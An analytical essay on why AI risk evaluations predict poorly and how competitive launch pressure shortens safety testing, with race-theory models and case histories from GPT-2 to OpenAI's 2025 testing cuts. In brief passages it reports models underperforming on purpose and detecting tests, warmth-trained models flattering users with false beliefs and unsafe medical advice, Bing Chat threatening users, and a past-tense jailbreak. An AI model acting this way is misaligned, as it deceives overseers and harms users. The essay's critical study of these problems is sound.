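# The immature science of measuring AI risk, and the pressure to launch before harms are understood

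## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating a computer for someone. Companies test each new model before they release it. Some of these tests check whether the model is safe, for instance whether it would help a novice build a weapon or encourage a user in a dangerous belief. Companies use the results in deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

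Many researchers, several official reviews and some of the companies themselves doubt that the tests can bear this weight. Their argument joins three claims:

1. The instruments for measuring AI risk do not yet predict what happens in use.
2. Launch pressure, meaning commercial or competitive reasons to release a system early, shortens the time in which developers apply those instruments. (Theorists of technology races had modelled this well before the first popular chatbots.)
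3. Harms then appear that nobody can yet explain.

The claim that tests of AI risk are weak partly undercuts the complaint that they are rushed. If the tests predict little, running them for another six weeks would add little information. To link a hurried launch to a harm, the argument must also assume that more time, or better tests, would have revealed the harm before release.

One can check this premise case by case by asking whether someone at the company noticed a warning sign but lacked the time to follow it up, and whether a test that already existed shows the fault when run on the same model afterwards. One can also ask whether the harm instead built up over months of use, among people unlike anyone in the tests.

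In May 2026 more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. In the resulting document, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that established methods, such as adversarial testing and monitoring, would probably have prevented some recent incidents ("many" in the summary). Where they are right, the science was good enough but nobody applied it properly, and a hurried launch is one plausible reason. But their judgement is about incidents as a group, so it doesn't establish the cause of any particular one.

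### Hazard, risk and the tests

A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its users believe is a hazard. If it agrees with a user that their heart pills are poison, and the user stops taking them and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition from product-safety standards and applies it to AI. Examining a model alone is therefore not enough to determine its risk, because the likelihood of harm depends on who uses the model, how often, and what could prevent a bad answer from causing an injury.

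An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. Validity is the degree to which it measures the thing people say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another person grades it. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms heavy every morning is reliable without being valid. In the same way, a multiple-choice exam in virology might give a model the same high score on every run and still show little about whether the model could help anyone in a laboratory. AI evaluations have trouble on both counts: Ziosi and colleagues cite work in which small changes in the wording of a prompt, or in how the tester sets up the test, move the results. (Some writers use "reliability" for an AI system that works consistently. Here it always refers to the test.)

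An upper bound is the highest ability or failure rate that is still plausible given the test results. It matters because most release decisions depend on how bad things could be, which an average score does not measure.

The last term, capability threshold, comes from company policy. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document setting out which model abilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level at which the company would stop further development until its safeguards met a specified standard. These thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that they indicate that a harm is possible but tend to leave out what makes it likely or unlikely, such as how many capable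 attackers there are and what else those attackers lack. A company can therefore measure an ability accurately and still have a poor idea of the risk.

### An invented example: ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations with a new chatbot, and the chatbot never encourages a user to do something dangerous. The company expects people to have a billion conversations with it. The example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test of this form.

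If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance that all 10,000 have no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. When *p* is 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. At any higher rate that result would be less likely, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. For any large sample with no failures, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Over a billion conversations, a rate of 3 in 10,000 comes to 300,000 failures.

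Ten thousand conversations without a failure are consistent with 300,000 failures to come, but also with none, so the 300,000 figure is not a forecast.

Even this bound depends heavily on test conversations being like real ones. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are long exchanges with people in acute distress, that the chatbot fails in one in ten of those, and that the test set contains none of them. The chatbot would then fail a million times in a billion conversations, more than three times the supposed maximum. Testing ten million conversations of the original kind without finding a failure would lower the calculated bound to 300 failures in a billion, but the chatbot would still fail a million times. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognised every failure.

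The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. The limits of a model's abilities are harder to estimate than its failure rates, because there is no sampling formula for them. A model that fails a task in the test may succeed later with more attempts, better software tools or more computing time. Some developers try to reduce the bias by testing a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This brings the lower bound closer to the true worst case, but it does not provide an upper bound.

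### What a mature measuring science has

People who call AI evaluation immature are usually comparing it with an older field, where practitioners agree on what to measure, know roughly how large their errors are, and have a record of predictions that came true. In such a field, someone other than the maker also sets the standard that the product must meet.

In American aviation, by comparison, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

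Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mostly set their own thresholds and rarely express them as probabilities of harm. They also use different baselines. One compares the risk from a new model with what an unaided person could do, another with its own previous model, and another with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline which moves with every release can hide a steady rise in risk, because each model looks only slightly riskier than the last and nobody adds up the increases. To account for known error, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to leave a safety margin below their thresholds, which allows for flaws in the tests and later gains in ability. Many company frameworks have no such margin.

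The field's youth explains only part of this. By the rule in the example above, showing a failure rate below one in a billion through trials alone would take three billion trials without a failure, and aviation does not rely on that method. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power trace accidents back to their possible causes and faults forward to their possible consequences, and estimate the probability of each step. This requires understanding the parts. A large AI model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Unlike an airliner, which has one job, a general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses to test against. Better tests will not remove that difference, so the term "immature" may be slightly too optimistic.

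### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest official account of these difficulties. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and over a hundred experts contributed, including nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation gap, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice or what risk it will pose. Test scores often overstate how much practical work a model can do, and the tests can also miss dangers.

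Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations. Many benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are named for. For example, a model can pass a multiple-choice test by using shortcuts. Some models have also scored below their real ability in experiments, and some can now tell when they are being tested. Finally, a benchmark that the best models nearly always pass no longer shows which of them is more capable.

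Models' benchmark scores also may not match how they behave. In the most telling study Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more accurate originals. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only once people are using the system. The study also supports a less gloomy reading, since the researchers found the errors by measuring for them, so a more suitable test could catch what the benchmarks missed. In a second study, from medicine, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This evidence came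 from actual use, but the figure is the total number of interactions and doesn't show how often the answers were unsafe.

The remaining limitation is that testers cannot think of everything. Safety training has taught models to refuse many harmful requests, but researchers found that simply rephrasing a request in the past tense could get around the refusal. Developers can test for a trick like this once someone has described it, but until then it is missing from the test set, like the distressed users in the invented example.

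### The evidence dilemma

The people who most need measurements of AI risk often cannot wait for good ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for firm evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations and does not say which error is worse.

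In 2024, members of Congress from California, and then Governor Gavin Newsom in his veto, opposed a state bill on advanced AI because it addressed future risks that nobody had yet observed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. This argument is strongest when the companies themselves hold the missing information. Requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents produces evidence, and is easier to reverse than a ban. California and the European Union have since adopted rules of this sort, but it is too early to know how much useful information they will yield. The rules also do not help a government with the harder choice of whether to hold back a particular model.

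The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) sorts the obstacles to managing AI risk into four groups, only one of which is about science.

**Gaps in scientific understanding** include the evaluation gap, the opacity of models, and the mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want. Developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

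**Information asymmetries** arise because developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but they disclose only part of this, sometimes for fair reasons such as security or trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

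**Market failures.** Much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who neither made nor bought it, which weakens the maker's incentive to prevent it. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. These are claims about incentives, and showing that a given company cut its testing short because of them would take separate evidence.

**Institutional design and coordination.** The best models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Products in many sectors and countries rely on the same few models, so one fault can appear in many places at once, under regulators who may not be talking to each other.

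The grouping matters for the three-part argument because the remedies differ. Better tests would narrow the scientific gaps without changing a competitor's release date, while a slower release schedule would give testers more time to run the same tests.

### How immature, and in what way

The *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence up to December 2025. The Singapore Consensus is seven months newer and no less critical of AI evaluation. In it, Bengio and colleagues call evaluation "an emerging science and immature field" and state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. However, they consider the science comparatively mature for sexual abuse imagery, where the field lacks common standards and companies willing to adopt them.

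These documents share authors, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus. The computer scientist Stephen Casper worked on both, and on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. However, contributors to the Singapore Consensus also include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, companies that have reason to defend the tests.

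*Open Problems* lists 39 unresolved problems across the stages of ordinary risk management, from planning to mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues label each as a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to put into practice what people already agree on. Fewer than a quarter involve a lack of consensus, including how to keep tests valid and repeatable as models change and how to infer real-world effects from test results. About half are problems of fit, such as how to define acceptable risk in terms of harm when companies define it in terms of what their models can do, or how to foresee harms that emerge only after other firms have built a model into their products.

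Roughly a dozen of the listed problems are failures of practice, including weak incentives to monitor systems after release and the lack of arrangements to keep outside assessors independent of the companies they assess. The authors present the list as illustrative and caution that a topic may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to state its problems, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Even so, developers and regulators could start on the failures of practice now, with the tests they already have.

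## Theories of racing and early launches, 2013 to 2024

A company that wants its AI system to be safe may still test it for less time than it thinks wise, because it also has to consider when its rivals will launch. A two-player game is enough to show why.

### Two firms choosing how long to test

Suppose two firms are building similar chatbots, and each must choose between long and short testing. The numbers are invented. The market is worth 20, and firms that launch together earn 10 each. A firm that launches first earns 15 and leaves 5 for the other. Long testing costs 1. Short testing saves that money but leads to accidents, which cost the firm 3 on average in lawsuits and lost customers. In the table, Firm A's profit comes first.

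| | Firm B tests long | Firm B tests short |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests long** | 9, 9 | 4, 12 |
| **Firm A tests short** | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B tests long, A earns 12 by testing short and 9 by testing long. If B tests short, A earns 7 by testing short and 4 by testing long. So A tests short whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 7, when both could have earned 9 by testing long. Neither firm has misjudged the risk or stopped caring about it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and its outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

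In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom in this way, since they also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for their safety failures. Making firms pay for accidents also works in the example. Short testing gains a firm 5 in sales and saves it 1 in testing, so once accidents cost the firm more than 6, long testing is better whatever the rival does. If accidents do 8 worth of damage but the firm pays only 3 because the rest falls on bystanders, short testing is still better for the firm. A law that made it pay the full 8 would make long testing better.

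Liability is limited, however, by what a company can pay. If bankruptcy limited the firm's expected bill to 5, short testing would again be its better option. Liability also works only if the firm can estimate the bill, and Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies, customers and regulators had very little ability to measure the expected harm from an AI system. Even under a perfect law, a firm will test too little if it expects its accidents to cost 3 when they will cost 8. This is one way weak measurement and launch pressure make each other worse.

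The gain from launching first matters just as much. If the early launcher gained only 1 in sales, both firms would test long at the original accident cost of 3. Askell and colleagues concede that the gain may be small, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

Reputation can change the game in a different way. Suppose customers punish a careless firm by a further 4, but only when a careful rival shows them what they could have had. Testing short against a careful rival now earns 8 instead of 12, so each firm wants to do whatever the other does. Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability a firm assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is then the better choice when

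*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the payoff when both are careful, *b* when only the firm itself is careful, *c* when only the rival is, and *d* when neither is. With 9, 4, 8 and 7, the firm needs to be more than 75% confident in its rival. Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, helps.

Repeated dealings also help, because a firm that breaks an understanding on one launch can expect retaliation on the next. But rivals have to be able to see the breach, and it's hard to tell from outside whether a company has tested properly. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the US nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

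### Skill, secrecy and the number of rivals

The best-known formal model of an AI race is older and more abstract. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
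3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. When it is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

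When µ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so the one that takes the fewest precautions tends to win. Skill matters more as µ grows.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

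*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and disaster follows half the time. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both take complete precautions.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', capable teams can be careful and only weak teams take large risks. The equilibrium level of safety is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

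If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety at least Δ below the leader's. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, because this is the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worth the extra risk to the runner-up. At full enmity, the leader's safety level therefore equals its lead. A team that is 0.1 ahead sets its safety at 0.1, and its victory has a 90% chance of causing disaster.

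Putting two sets of values into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, *e* = 1 | µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, ignorance is safest in both columns. Learning about rivals adds further danger in the first column, because teams that discover they are nearly level abandon their precautions. It reduces the danger in the second column, where skill and enmity both matter less. "Information" here means knowledge of who is ahead, so the model has no bearing on whether companies should publish the results of their safety tests.

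The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. The model adds a measure of decisiveness, *m*, so that a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% when *m* is 50. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this model, except in highly decisive races, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less.

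An early lead in the chatbot market has not looked very decisive. OpenAI had a large lead at the end of 2022, but three years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

Recent models more closely resemble real companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could therefore improve safety in some conditions, which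 complicates competition policy.

Other theorists doubt that racing is inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In its model, a government either pauses or accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from losing control of the system can outweigh the benefit of winning.

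All of these results apply only where there is a real prize for speed and a real trade-off between speed and safety.

### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices,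 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings in the title come from later exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players tended to copy their rivals. For someone who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

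The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe when they were behind, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

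Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. Unsafe play also paid more in every round, which would tempt even someone without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant, but still conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. The copying result fits the reputation version of the two-firm game, in which each firm does what it expects the other to do. It is a reasonable hypothesis to test against the history.

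### GPT-2, 2019: a slow release with little at stake

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

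Researchers gathered some evidence during the nine months. OpenAI reported in August that in one group of readers surveyed by Cornell University researchers, 72% found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Terrorism researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The full model scored only slightly higher for credibility than the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made the company more willing to release it.

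The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed with similar staged releases. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay was becoming less effective. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the exercise as a precedent for higher-stakes decisions. Setting that precedent carried little commercial risk for OpenAI, which had no product built on GPT-2 and no customers to lose.

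### ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview". Business customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which may explain why OpenAI published no detailed safety assessment for the launch. ChatGPT had more than a million users within six days, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022).

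Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had offered it only to a small number of people. Its management now declared a "code red". Citing a company memo and a recording, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* in December 2022 that Google had reassigned staff to help develop and release AI products, including some from Trust and Safety, which deals with harmful content. A follow-up story, carried by the Deccan Herald in January 2023, described internal slides with plans for more than 20 new products. Google made accuracy and safety priorities for a search engine with chatbot features. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. A Google spokeswoman said the company continued to test its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

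These documents are good evidence that a rival's launch changed Google's plans and, for some products, its stated safety aims. Neither story reports a test that Google cut short or a harm that followed. Google had earlier held back for commercial reasons as well as out of caution, since a chatbot that answers questions directly gives users fewer reasons to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue.

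An October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, went further and described frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. It contrasted this with the conduct of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which held back its Claude chatbot until another company had released something similarly capable. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Her position gave her unusual knowledge of the industry, but it was still uncertain whether ChatGPT's release had caused the corner-cutting.

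### Bing Chat and GPT-4, 2023

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to the first users on February 7, 2023. Within days, people published conversations in which it insisted on the wrong year, insulted them or made threats. In the most famous one, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On February 15, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. It added that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Two days later, it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, but it soon began to relax these limits.

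The conversations, the explanation and the fix are all on record. They fit the problem of the ten thousand clean conversations, in which testing misses a failure because real users do something testers did not. But long conversations are easy to test once someone thinks of it, so a few more weeks might have revealed the fault.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed that some small trials had included it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

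OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on March 14, 2023. The company said it had spent more than six months after training on making the model safer, and had brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. In the safety document published with the model, OpenAI gave the period as eight months and cited the danger of a race as one reason for taking so long. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait. Microsoft revealed on launch day that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along, so the public had been using a version of the model for the last five weeks of the testing period.

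GPT-4 is a counterexample to the simplest theory of racing, because OpenAI, which was in the lead and faced intense demand for its products, held the finished model for half a year. The case also shows how a commercial partner can shorten such a delay.

### The first safety frameworks, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with ascending safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. The company would pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, and resume once they were adequate. OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, under which it scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower in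 every area with safeguards in place.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks.

The companies acknowledged that the science was unsettled. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative", Anthropic described its commitments as a "current best guess", and Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory" and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects these statements and calls such policies "if-then commitments".

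In terms of the two-firm game, a company's public framework can raise a rival's confidence that the company will be careful, but only if outsiders can check whether the company follows it. In 2024 they mostly could not. The companies chose the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. They could also rewrite their commitments, as several did in 2026.

### GPT-4o and the resignations of May 2024

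OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a faster model that could also hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the process, that staff had felt pressured to rush the tests required by the new Preparedness Framework to meet the launch date. They had squeezed the tests into one week. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

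An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the framework, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the testing had been done in a single week. The team member said this was enough time to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. Both sides accept that the timetable was compressed, but they disagree about whether this made the testing inadequate.

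The safety work also extended beyond that week. According to the safety document that OpenAI published in August 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. Testing continued after the launch partly because OpenAI had not yet released the new voice features. OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas. Those scores would have permitted the launch, so a longer test would have changed the decision only if it had found something else, and the scores don't show whether it would have.

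The day after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike said that they were leaving. Together they had led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI soon dissolved it. Leike wrote on May 17 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint is first-hand evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but he did not mention the GPT-4o tests. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

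The public evidence links the rushed week and the resignations only by date. Better-documented cuts in testing time came in 2025.

### Learning by releasing, and harms that cannot be undone

In an April 2023 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI made a serious argument for releasing systems before anyone fully understands them. However much a company tests a system, it cannot foresee all the ways people will use or abuse it, so it has to learn from real use. It should therefore release systems gradually to more people, improving the safeguards at each step. Gradual release also gives the public and governments time to adapt to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

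Bing Chat is good evidence for this. Users found the problem with long conversations in about a week, the harm was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft could limit conversation length for everyone at once. If evaluations miss problems that appear only in real use, as the evaluation gap implies, then keeping a system in the laboratory for longer has diminishing returns.

But the argument supports gradual release, which is different from early release. GPT-2 went out in four stages over nine months, with research by outside partners between them. ChatGPT went from no users to a million in under a week, so there were hardly any stages for the company to learn from. The argument also doesn't justify compressed testing, because a company can run every test it has and then release slowly.

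Karnofsky extends this logic from products to risk management. Mature risk practices took decades to develop in other industries. Waiting for them could mean either halting AI for decades or advancing it without any risk practices, and he thinks the second is more likely. He therefore argues that companies should adopt rough thresholds now, test them, and revise them often. He would rather critics ask how quickly a framework improves than fault it for lacking rigour. Because governments find it harder to revise their rules, he suggests lighter measures for them, such as requiring companies to publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits while leaving the details to the companies.

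Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument is still a persuasive case against waiting, and it calls for more caution than companies would otherwise show. Its weakness is that a company may get no feedback for years on a threshold meant to prevent a biological attack, and then get it too late, whereas users complain about an annoying chatbot the same day. Without feedback, a company has little besides its own convenience to guide its revisions, and it can loosen a rough commitment as easily as tighten it.

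The main reply to both arguments is that some harms cannot be undone. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that a "wait and see" approach exposes the public to whatever failures come first, which is especially concerning when those failures could be irreversible or catastrophic. They expected such failures to become more likely as systems grew more capable and more widely used. A release can itself be irreversible, because although Microsoft could shorten every Bing conversation overnight, a company cannot recall model files that others have copied. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through its own servers in 2022, planning to release the model's files later. The files leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

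The strength of this reply depends on the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate disasters from which civilisation could recover from permanent ones, such as extinction. They argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence, because serious harm at one step does not show that the rest would follow. By that standard, the launches from 2019 to 2024 do not show that any company risked a permanent catastrophe. The reply is more convincing about future systems, and about harms that are irreversible for the person who suffers them. After a user's death, a company can change its chatbot to protect other users, but it cannot undo that death. Releasing in stages limits a harm only if it appears while few people are exposed, and soon enough for the company to stop before the next stage.

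## Shorter testing and the GPT-4o update, 2025

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. Its sources were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to a news summary from the same day, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, whereas GPT-4 had received six months of testing. OpenAI was then testing o3, a model that works through a problem in text before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one person still testing for the company, who called the shorter testing reckless, saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

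The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that they also objected to what OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a chosen set of examples. Such training may make a seemingly harmless model more useful to a weapon-maker, so these tests come closer to the worst case. But OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

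OpenAI defended the shorter timetable rather than disputing it. The company said automation had made testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

### What automation can speed up

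Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which adopts the argument about automation as policy. It separates "scalable evaluations", which run automatically, from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may conclude that the model needs nothing more. OpenAI says it needs tests that can keep up with its more frequent releases, and that it will use periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work.

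Under this policy, a testing period of a few days can be normal for a model with low automated scores and is not necessarily a lapse. Whether such short testing is adequate depends on whether those scores track the danger, and running the tests faster does not make them more valid.

The policy also narrows the fine-tuning commitment, mentioning fine-tuning as a step to take if OpenAI plans to release the model's files. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). Other specialists welcomed the framework's clearer risk categories.

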